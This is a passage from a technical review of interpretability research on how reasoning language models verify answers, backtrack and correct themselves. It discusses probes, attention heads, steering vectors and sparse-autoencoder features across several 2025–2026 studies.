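to the residual stream. The vectors v<sub>j</sub> are fixed, and the current activations set the weights m<sub>j</sub>. In each layer, Lee and colleagues picked the 50 vectors most similar to each direction. Several of the valid vectors promote words like "success" and "correctly", and several of the invalid ones promote Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough".

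Switching off the valid vectors lowered the probability of "this" after a right answer from 0.98 to between about 0.5 and 0.7 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" remained the most likely word. Oddly, switching off the invalid vectors as well did more to stop the model from accepting right answers. This is because an inactive neuron in this network has a slightly negative weight instead of zero, so an inactive "invalid" vector enters the sum with its sign reversed and pushes a little towards success.

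For the other half of the search, the researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the target in the prompt. When the model had just produced a right answer, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention there (an appendix reports 25). All but one were in layer 22 or earlier, while the clearest valid vectors were mostly in later layers, so the heads could be activating them. To find which heads mattered most, the researchers scored each one by how strongly its output weights would activate the valid vectors, then switched heads off one at a time.

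On 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and accepted, switching off all 33 heads, or only three of them in layer 17, almost always made it reject the correct solution and keep trying combinations. The valid vectors' activations dropped sharply, often to zero or below. This model therefore meets both parts of the definition, since heads that attend back to the target activate vectors for success, which help produce the words "this works".

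Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify a full circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads led to different sets, mostly of 8 to 17 heads, that also disabled verification when turned off. All 300 test puzzles involved right answers, so the experiment shows that the model needs these heads to accept a match, but not how it rejects a mismatch. The model may output "not" by default when it detects no match.

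### From one puzzle to a general model

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on the untrained base model, with five worked puzzles in the prompt so that it would use the same format. Switching off the heads that attend back to the target disabled verification nearly every time, counting cases where the model rejected a right answer and then accepted it. Switching off the three layer-17 heads had less effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This fits the other evidence that such training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

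The result carried over less well to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. The team found similar vectors for success and failure, but they had to lower the attention threshold to 5%, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads. The smaller set they picked from these still had 351 heads, 18% of the total. Even with those heads turned off, the model usually recovered. In one case, it marked a right answer as wrong, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

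So the general model probably has more than one way to make this comparison. Switching off 18% of its heads could also disrupt much more than verification. The experiment still used Countdown, with the target in the prompt, so it doesn't show how the model checks anything else.

### Reading correctness from activations

Most reasoning problems don't state a target, and the main internal evidence for these problems comes from probes. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. They split each chain at words like "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model extract the intermediate answer from each piece, and labelled it right or wrong using the answer key. They then trained small probes to predict these labels from the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. Many of the best probes were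 linear.

The main measure of the probes is AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In most cases the probes had an AUC above 0.7 when tested on the kind of problem they were trained on, and the best one exceeded 0.9 on AIME. Accuracy is less useful. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the MATH probe was right 80% of the time, but about 77% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct, so labeling every answer correct would have done almost as well.

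The probes were also fairly well calibrated: of the answers they gave a 70% chance, roughly 70% were right. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) · |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

where n<sub>b</sub> of the N predictions fall in bin b. The error was mostly 0.1 or less, with a maximum of 0.14.

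Transfer was good between the two easier mathematics collections and uneven elsewhere. These are the AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where GSM8K is grade-school mathematics and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

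Even the probe trained on logic did poorly on logic. On AIME, all three were badly calibrated, with errors of 0.25 to 0.31, although that test had only 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in an ordinary Llama model and suggest that training on long chains may strengthen self-verification. Later results make this less convincing. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the final answer to a MATH problem would be wrong. The AUC was 0.95 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

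### Correctness or difficulty?

A probe can predict success without detecting the result of a check. If the activations show that a problem is hard, the probe can predict a wrong answer before the model has produced one. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before it appeared in the text. Yuan and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.79 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using only the first step of the chain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a probe that predicts success before the chain starts, when the model cannot yet have checked a candidate.

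Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by sampling several attempts at the same problem and comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong ones. Wrong attempts got clearly higher error scores in three of four ordinary models, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty. The difference was not significant in the model distilled from R1, the only reasoning model they tested, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. Difficulty could therefore explain most of the signal in that model.

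Their selection test also suggests that difficulty matters a lot. They drew 12 attempts at each problem from the 3-billion-parameter model and kept the one the probe rated most likely to be right. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so a probe that could reliably tell right attempts from wrong ones would have come much closer to that figure.

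### Whether the model uses the signal

None of these probing studies shows that a general reasoning model uses the signal to check its answers. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to end chains early and save tokens, which shows that an outside program can use the signal. They didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses it too.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) criticise that study for leaving out unfinished chains and for probing only the last layer, where the computation that produced the signal is over. When they ran one of the same models on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its chains exceeded the 10,000-token limit that Zhang and colleagues used in the early-stopping test.

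Nwadike and colleagues trained their own model, with only 3 million parameters, on a version of Countdown that marks each backtrack explicitly. They probed for two things: whether the final answer would be right, and whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers. (They give an example of a dead end that isn't one. They describe 425 as out of reach from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50/10) = 425. Some of the reachability labels may be wrong too, but this wouldn't affect the labels for final answers.)

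By the end of a chain, the AUC for the final answer was about 0.94. But steering along the correctness directions didn't reliably improve the model's answers. On 256 puzzles, one method fixed 5 answers and spoiled 4, and another fixed 3 and spoiled 7. Yuan and colleagues found similar results in larger models, where steering away from the error direction during generation gained at most 4 percentage points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

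That conclusion goes further than the experiments. If a model uses an internal signal to judge candidates, pushing the signal towards "correct" should make it accept more candidates, including wrong ones, as happened when Lee and colleagues made their model accept 52 for a target of 46. The steering doesn't correct the arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect better answers even if the model uses the signal. A better test would be to push the signal towards "wrong" just after a right answer and see whether the model checks again or abandons the answer. Nwadike and colleagues did find that steering changed how often their model backtracked, but without a consistent pattern.

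Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, raised accuracy by steering models along a correctness direction. They told models to answer briefly without explanation, then compared the activations before right and wrong answers. They could read the difference in most attention heads, but only a few were useful for steering. Steering those raised accuracy on GSM8K by 16 percentage points on average. However, they measured the direction at the end of the prompt, before there was any candidate answer to check. In their examples, the steered models wrote a short derivation where they had previously just stated an answer. That suggests the direction makes a model work the problem out rather than verify an answer.

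The survey by Hu and colleagues cites work that finds a close relation between encoded correctness and reflection in reasoning models. This is closer to evidence that the models use the encoded information, but the same relation could arise if harder problems lead to both more errors and more reflection.

### Problems with no target in the prompt

Lee and colleagues distinguish checks against something in the prompt from checks that draw on general knowledge. They speculate that both kinds involve similar directions in the activations, but they traced only the first kind. When the prompt contains nothing to check an answer against, the studies above show that activations still carry information about whether the answer is likely to be right. These studies don't show what computes this information, or that the model acts on it.

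A model can sometimes create its own target. After solving an equation, it can substitute the solution and see whether the two sides match. It can test a general formula against a direct count of a small case. Both methods put two numbers in the text, which heads like those in the Countdown model could then compare. A narrow mechanism could plausibly support much broader checking in this way, but this remains a conjecture.

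It also wouldn't cover a long proof or a partly recalled date, where there may be no second number. The probe studies don't help much with these cases, because they used mathematics and multiple-choice logic problems, which could be labeled from an answer key.

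## Backtracking: leaving one line of reasoning for another

After a failed check, the model could patch the last line, start again, or return to an earlier point and take a different path. Backtracking means abandoning the current line of reasoning to return to an earlier point or try another approach. It differs from verification, which may change nothing, and from self-correction, which must end with a correct result. A model that drops a correct method because the algebra looks messy has backtracked, though no check failed and the answer may get worse.

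*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) includes part of a chain in which the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B looks for the smallest m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The model reaches an equation with no solution, cites a standard theorem that guarantees one, and attributes this to a mistake in expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. It backtracks to that step, where it had in fact dropped the "+ 1". Its final answer, 134, satisfies the divisibility condition, so the repair probably worked, but the answer is still wrong because 110 also satisfies the condition and is smaller.

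### What a count of "wait" picks up

Many studies measure backtracking by counting words from a list. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, use the share of words in a chain that are "wait" or "hmm". They compared this measure with labels from GPT-4o and from people and found it acceptable for their purposes.

Models use "wait" for several purposes, though. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point where the model's probability for its answer jumps. Before the jump, models typically use the word to reconsider their reasoning or to extend it, as in "Wait, that's interesting. So ...", which continues the same line of reasoning. After the jump, they tend to use it to re-examine a result they already have. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studied an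 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 and found a small set of internal features that make "wait" more or less likely. Different features led to different behaviours, including restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Of these, only restarting is clearly backtracking.

Even a perfect count of backtracks wouldn't show how often a model changes its answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that about 87% of chains from three 32-billion-parameter models contained only one distinct answer, yet the chains proposed an answer about eight times on average. In most of these chains, then, the model repeatedly left its answer and returned to it.

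### Ten choices in a row

Backtracking can make a search much shorter. Suppose a problem requires ten choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the model learns that an attempt failed only after finishing it, and must then start from scratch, it needs 1,024 attempts on average. If it spots each wrong choice at once and chooses again, it needs two tries per choice on average, or 20 in total.

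There are cases in between:

| What the model does about mistakes | Average number of choices |
|---|---|
| Finishes all ten choices, then starts again from the beginning | 10,240 |
| Spots a mistake at once, but starts again from the beginning | 2,046 |
| Checks after every fifth choice and returns to the last point that passed | 320 |
| Spots a mistake at once and redoes only that choice | 20 |

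The second row has perfect verification but still takes a hundred times as many choices as the last, because the model discards its correct choices along with the wrong one. Delaying checks also increases the total. If the model checks after every k choices, the average total is 10 · 2<sup>k</sup>, so each extra choice between checks doubles it. False alarms add far less. If the model in the last row also rejects a tenth of its right choices, the average rises only from 20 to about 22.

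This supports DeepSeek's explanation that majority voting did so little for GPT-4o because separate attempts can't build on one another. But real problems aren't divided into ten labelled choices, and a bad method can look fine for thousands of tokens.

### A theory of search within a chain

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when this kind of saving is possible for a model that keeps its failed attempts in the chain. They make four main assumptions:

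- From any correct partial solution, the model picks a correct next step with probability at least γ.
- After a failed attempt, the model names one wrong step. Once the same first mistake has appeared in at least m<sub>r</sub> failed attempts, the model names that mistake with probability at least p<sub>r</sub>. Otherwise it names a later wrong step.
- Naming a step makes the model less likely to take it again. If ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the step's original score and the model has named it n times, its new score is ℓ<sub>0</sub> − ηn. Each naming divides the step's relative likelihood by e<sup>η</sup>.
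- The model can resume from any earlier point, except one that builds on a step it has already named as wrong.

Consider a solution with N steps and at most W options at each. Wolf and colleagues prove that the model finds it with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of attempts that is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

N·W·m<sub>r</sub> + (N·W / (p<sub>r</sub>η)) · log(1/γ) + (1/p<sub>r</sub>²) · log(1/δ)

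The first two terms grow in proportion to N, so going from 10 steps to 20 roughly doubles them, while the average for starting from scratch rises from 1,024 attempts to more than a million.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose the model finds mistakes only in the second half of each attempt until it has eliminated all of those. If every wrong start still leaves at least two ways to continue, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first 2<sup>N/2</sup> attempts, which is about a million for a 40-step solution. If the model instead finds mistakes within a fixed distance of where they happened, the number of attempts grows exponentially with that distance, as in the ten-choice example.

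Wolf and colleagues also argue that ruling out wrong steps is safer than encouraging steps that look right. Their proof shows that encouraging a wrong step lowers the chance of success. But ruling out a right step also does harm, and the theorem is useful only if the model doesn't do that too often. Ruling out steps may still be safer than encouraging them, but the proof doesn't establish this.

Wolf and colleagues suggest why training might produce this behaviour. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, each stage of training adds one more attempt to the chain. The best way to use earlier reflections is then the same downweighting rule, with η = log(p<sub>r</sub>/(1 − p<sub>r</sub>)), where p<sub>r</sub> is the probability that a reflection is right. If reflections are right three quarters of the time, each one should cut a step's relative likelihood by a factor of three. Wolf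 and colleagues say that this idealised version doesn't fully model real training.

In one test of whether a model can locate errors, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct received arithmetic chains and solved equations, each with one inserted mistake, and had to name the earliest wrong step. Many of its answers named exactly that step, and a small number named later ones. This supports the assumption that a model can locate slips in calculation when something prompts it to look for them. It is weaker evidence that a model can recognize a badly chosen method, where every line may be correct but not lead to a solution.

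The fourth assumption often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models can loop back to points they had already ruled out, and that this accounts for many of the unsuccessful chains. Their theorem therefore describes a model that searches better than the ones they tested.

### Early repairs and late clusters

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied how backtracks are distributed in real chains of thought. They had Qwen3-8B write 100 chains for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking turned off, then scored how strongly each line backtracked, from a small recheck to abandoning an approach. Their broad definition of backtracking includes redoing a derivation. They counted backtracks that start within 500 words of each other as one burst.

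These are their results for AIME 2024, counting only moderate to severe backtracks (scores of at least 50 or 60, hence the ranges):

| | Chains with right answers | Chains with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with at least one such backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first one | About 2,500 words | About 3,500 words |
| Bursts of two or more, per chain | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Share of backtracks inside such bursts | 47–50% | 79–80% |
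| Chance that a line in the last twentieth of the chain is a backtrack | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

Most successful chains have an early backtrack, and it tends to come sooner than in failed chains, though this may be partly because successful chains are shorter. An early backtrack is therefore not a sign of failure. Repeated backtracking near the end is a much worse sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the same pattern on AIME 2025 and in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

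The theory would predict late bursts in a model that can't find an early mistake and keeps changing the steps after it. But the bursts may not cause the failure. The averages pool all the problems, so harder problems could produce both more bursts and more wrong answers. A chain also tends to stop soon after the model settles on an answer, which by itself would mean fewer bursts near the end of successful chains.

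A more direct test is to measure whether the model becomes more likely to reach the right answer after it reconsiders. Wolf and colleagues used chains written for AIME 2025 problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They cut the chains about every 1,000 tokens and had the model continue from each cut to see how often it reached the right answer. In successful chains, this rate usually climbed in several stages, with some reversals. In failed chains, it stayed low and erratic. When they split the successful chains at points where the model corrected itself, most revisions barely changed the rate, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a small number of backtracks.

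### A direction that causes backtracking

The first clear internal evidence came from steering. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the sentences in chains of thought by models distilled from R1. Their definition of backtracking is close to the one used here. Backtracking made up a larger share of the distilled models' sentences than of ordinary models' sentences.

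For each layer, the team computed a steering vector from the activations around backtracking passages. They estimated how much each layer's vector would affect the next token and chose a layer near the middle of the network, such as layer 12 of the 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the vectors in three distilled models on 50 new tasks. The models backtracked more when the vector was added and less when it was subtracted.

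Because this vector came partly from the backtracking passages, it could reflect the words in those passages. Ward and colleagues addressed this by taking activations from earlier in the text, before the model had written "wait". In the same Llama model, the most effective vectors came from layer 10 and from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. These vectors raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" more than vectors taken at the backtrack did.

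They then ran the same chains through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had distilled R1 into, and computed a second vector from its activations. The four combinations came out like this:

| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | More backtracking | No backtracking |
| Base model | More backtracking, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

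The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always score between −0.05 and 0.05. Some similarity is unsurprising, since one model is a trained version of the other and both processed the same text. The steering results are more informative because they show that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, but that it has this effect only after further training. Like the results from the hybrid models, this suggests that training on chains of thought partly builds on what the base model already has.

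Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, amplifying the model's existing activations, and adding vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of them. But adding noise also made "Wait" noticeably more common in text that remained coherent, and they don't explain why.

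They also checked whether the vector only makes the model more likely to write a word like "wait". They multiplied it by the matrix that converts activations into token scores and found no significant boost for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to affect a step before the choice of word, though they still measured success by counting two words.

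The direction predicts backtracking poorly in unsteered chains. It is active in much of the text, often with no backtrack following, and some backtracks happen when it isn't active. Steering with it induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the model combines. They studied only one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

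### Features picked out by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features breaks activations down more finely than a single vector does. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the same distilled Llama model. They chose ten words typical of R1's chains of thought, picked the 200 features whose activity was most concentrated around those words, and kept 46 that they judged to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

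They steered ten of these features while the model solved problems, taking a majority vote over four answers. Steering the best feature raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30, and slightly shortened the chains, from about 12,400 tokens to 12,000. With the feature that lengthened chains the most, the model solved only one more problem than it did without steering. The gains therefore don't seem to come from extra rounds of reconsideration. Nine of the ten features were also the best performers in an earlier test on MATH-500, so their small gains on that benchmark partly reflect selection.

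Galichin and colleagues found none of the 46 features in the base model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ward and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different things. A feature chosen for its activity around words like "wait" at layer 19 may belong to the reaction that training added, while the layer-10 direction comes before that reaction. The test for presence was also strict, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the team repeated it on the reasoning model itself, with reasoning text, it recovered only 51–60% of the features.

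Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning at all. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text, then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. With the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, this activated 59 or 77 of the 100 features, depending on the dataset. Across all the models tested, they also examined 248 features that the inserted tokens had not activated. For every one, a language model could write ordinary text that activated the feature and reword reasoning text so that it no longer did.

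The criticism of the labels is fair, but Ma and colleagues used their own selection method, so they did not test the 46 features directly. They also tested whether a feature tracks reasoning in general, whatever the wording. A feature that helps the model write "Wait" could fail that test and still be part of how the model backtracks.

### The "society of thought"

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that reasoning models do well because their chains simulate a conversation between different perspectives. On 8,262 problems, they found that R1 asked and answered its own questions in more of its chains than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The difference was 34.5 percentage points after adjusting for chain length. Shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common in R1's chains.

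For a causal test, they went through the features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 15 of the distilled Llama model and chose one that marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". About two thirds of the places where it was active were conversations. They then added or subtracted this feature at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles:

| Steering strength | Accuracy | Change in verifications | Change in backtracks |
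|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 27.1% | – | – |
| +10 | 54.8% | +5.8 | +0.9 |

Doubling accuracy with one feature is a large effect, but it isn't entirely specific to this feature. Randomly chosen conversational features also did about 4 percentage points better than random non-conversational ones.

But the table provides little evidence that backtracking produced the gain. Subtracting the feature removed more backtracks than adding it created, and accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, only about a fifth of the improvement was mediated by verification, backtracking and the two kinds of planning that Gandhi and colleagues had counted. Kim and colleagues list verification and both kinds of planning as significant pathways, but not backtracking.

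It is also unclear whether the model needs several perspectives. A feature that makes it begin sentences with surprise could interrupt a failing line of reasoning and prompt a new attempt without representing different speakers. Kim and colleagues found some evidence from training that conversation helps. Base models rewarded mainly for accuracy became more conversational on their own, and small Qwen and Llama models improved faster when fine-tuned on dialogues than on monologues, particularly early in training. Dialogues may help because they contain more questions and objections, so monologues with as many objections would be a useful control.

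### Reversals in a model that doesn't write

A model can also reverse its choice without a chain of thought. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before producing a token. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each pass.

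The researchers gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 orders, and let it make 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. For example, the model first favoured "fish" when asked what starfish are classified as, then switched to "echinoderm".

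In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their three categories of wrong answer add up to 100%, so a third is the fairer comparison, and 72% is still far above that. Early passes seem to favour a superficial match, which later passes can override. The model also took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

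Only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal, which implies that the model was right less than 40% of the time in the other cases, on questions where guessing gives 25%. So the model is weak, and the test was small. It also only changed its preferred option, which is simpler than abandoning a method halfway through a solution. The result shows that a network can learn to revise a tentative choice without using words, but R1 and its relatives lack this model's loop, so their reversals could work differently.

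### When the model leaves and where it goes

Low confidence is a plausible trigger for backtracking. Cheng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each answer they proposed and found a direction in the activations that separates high stated confidence from low. Steering the models along this direction changed their stated confidence. It also changed the probability that the next token would begin a backtrack, about as effectively as steering along a direction taken from backtracking examples.

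This could explain several of the odder findings above. A base model can use a measure of uncertainty to predict text, but has no use for starting over in response to it. Uncertainty is often present but too weak to make a model change course, which would explain why the direction is active in so much of the text. Random noise might affect later layers in the same way as uncertainty. And a model that remains uncertain about a right answer could repeatedly abandon it and return to it, as in the chains with eight proposals and one answer. All of this is conjecture until someone compares the confidence direction with the one from Ward and colleagues in the same model.

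Confidence is probably not the only trigger for backtracking. In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied, removing the comparison with the target was enough to keep the model searching. A general reasoning model may respond to failed comparisons, contradictions and less specific signs of difficulty through different mechanisms.

Much less is known about which point a model returns to when it backtracks. The steering studies measure how often it leaves a line of reasoning, but none traces how the network selects that point.

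## Self-correction: turning a wrong answer into a right one

In self-correction, a model replaces a wrong result with a right one without outside help, either before or after it has a complete answer. Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 6 + 5. In an early repair, it might write 17 × 6 = 112, change it to 102 and then answer 107. In a late revision, it might answer 117, go back over its working and change the answer to 107.

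Revisions to a proposed answer, which come late in the chain, are much easier to count than corrections to intermediate steps, because a program can compare each proposed answer with an answer key, but no key lists the right value for every step. Studies disagree about whether reasoning models correct themselves partly because they look at different parts of the chain.

### What happens after the first answer

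Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, each problem and its chain with the lines numbered. This model only had to list the lines that state an answer or leave just a trivial last step, such as adding m and n when the problem asks for m + n. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted about 94%. A rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong, and the team treated the text between two successive candidates as one reflection.

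Over 90% of reflections were confirming, meaning the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Both figures make late revision look weaker than it is. The extraction prompt covers every restatement of an answer, so "therefore, 38" one line after "the answer is 38" counts as a confirming reflection. Most reflections also start from a right answer, so there is nothing to correct.

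It is more informative to compare the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer. By this measure, everything the models wrote after the first candidate gained them between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. That text took up 15% to 41% of their tokens, going by the averages in the paper's appendix (the main text gives a somewhat higher range). Averaging over the eight models gives this picture:

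| Benchmark | Candidates per chain | First candidate right | Gain by the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73% | +0.6 points |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62% | +2.1 |
| AMC | 4.6 | 88% | +0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.8 | 69% | +6.0 |
| MATH-500 | 5.6 | 91% | +3.8 |

The gains are smaller on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, than on OlympiadBench and MATH-500, where an answer can be a formula or a list. A first candidate answer that gives only part of a list, or is in the wrong form, could count as wrong, and completing or reformatting it would then look like a correction. So some of the six-point gain on OlympiadBench may not reflect any change in the mathematics.

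*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It looked at the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after a first answer. R1's checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and turned three right answers wrong.

Kang and colleagues also note that models reflect more on easier problems, which seems like a poor use of effort, but this finding depends on how reflection is measured. Six of the eight models gave more candidate answers on easier problems, though all eight wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. On easier problems, most of the models therefore restate their answer more often, in shorter passages.

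### From reflections to problems

A low correction rate per reflection can add up over a chain. If 2% of reflections correct a wrong answer and a model reflects ten times per problem, it makes 0.2 corrections per problem on average, so reflection could correct the answer on up to one problem in five. The share would be lower if some chains contained several corrections, as they would when a model switches back and forth between two answers.

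The chains in this study had fewer reflections than that. Averages ranged from 2.5 to 9.3 candidates per chain, depending on the model and benchmark, and the average over all chains was about 4.2, or just over three reflections. At 2% each, that makes about six corrections per 100 chains. The number of wrong first answers also limits how many corrections are possible. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidates per chain on MATH-500, but only 6% of its first answers were wrong, so it couldn't have corrected its answers to more than 6% of the problems.

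Rescues also have to be set against losses. Over all the chains, final answers were about 2.5 points more accurate than first candidates. If the models rescued six chains in 100, they must have spoiled three or four. If they rescued three, they spoiled hardly any. To tell these cases apart, we would need the number of chains in each of four groups:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
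| First answer right | Kept | Spoiled |
| First answer wrong | Rescued | Never fixed |

The accuracies that Kang and colleagues publish give the totals of the rows and columns, which fix only the difference between rescued and spoiled.

*FoE* (short for "forest of errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a chain's first complete solution with the solutions after it. It reports the shares for three of the four groups, leaving out the chains that were right both times. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the remaining chains went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. Across five models, on AIME 2025 and a set of hard science questions, chains went from right to wrong about 2 to 24 times as often as they went from wrong to right.

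This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' finding that the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first candidate. For accuracy to rise, rescues must have outnumbered losses. The two teams divide chains differently, which may explain the conflict. A model can try a second method, get a different, wrong result and still give its first answer as the final one. Until someone counts all four groups for the same chains, there is only weak evidence that late revision usually does harm or that it is harmless.

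An early-stopping experiment gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. The chains became 30% shorter, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that the model had gained after its first candidate, but the agreement is partly luck. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, although first candidates there had been only 0.4 points less accurate than final answers. The detector processes one sentence at a time and probably stopped some chains too soon.

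These gains look larger as a share of the errors available to fix. Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer was wrong 18.8% of the time, so a net gain of 3.5 points removes almost a fifth of its errors. The gain for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 removes less than a tenth.

### Mistakes that later steps build on

When a model's first answer is wrong, the mistake often lies many steps earlier, and everything after it depends on it. Researchers sometimes call this a thinking trap. The model can recheck its last few lines and find no error, because they follow logically from the mistake.

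Jiang and colleagues tested how hard it is for a model to recover from an early error. They found errors in the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's chains of thought, then inserted a remark later in the chain that pointed out the error. They sorted the model's responses into true corrections, refusals and fake corrections, in which the model edits the wording but keeps reasoning from the original mistake.

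| When the remark came | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | about 5% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The experiment separates noticing an error from repairing it, though it doesn't test self-correction, because the model was told about the error. Even then, the model rarely repaired an early error once it had finished a solution, so a better internal check would not be enough to make late revision work in this model. The repair rate might fall because more text now supports the mistake, or because the model has committed to an answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

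Correcting the first error in a sequence also slowed the appearance of new errors, but correcting only its consequences didn't. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theory of search, in which a model that repeatedly attributes an early mistake to later steps can need exponentially many attempts.

Chen and colleagues got a more hopeful result with a different intervention. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each chain off just after that answer, and prompted the model with questions about what had caused the failure, what would have happened otherwise and how to change its strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 right.

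Models seldom ask such questions without a prompt. When they reflect, they mostly just check whether something looks wrong. In one exception, R1 used its coordinates to calculate an area of 81 for a whole triangle, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of it. R1 worked out that the coordinates came from the code for drawing the figure and weren't to scale, and it started over.

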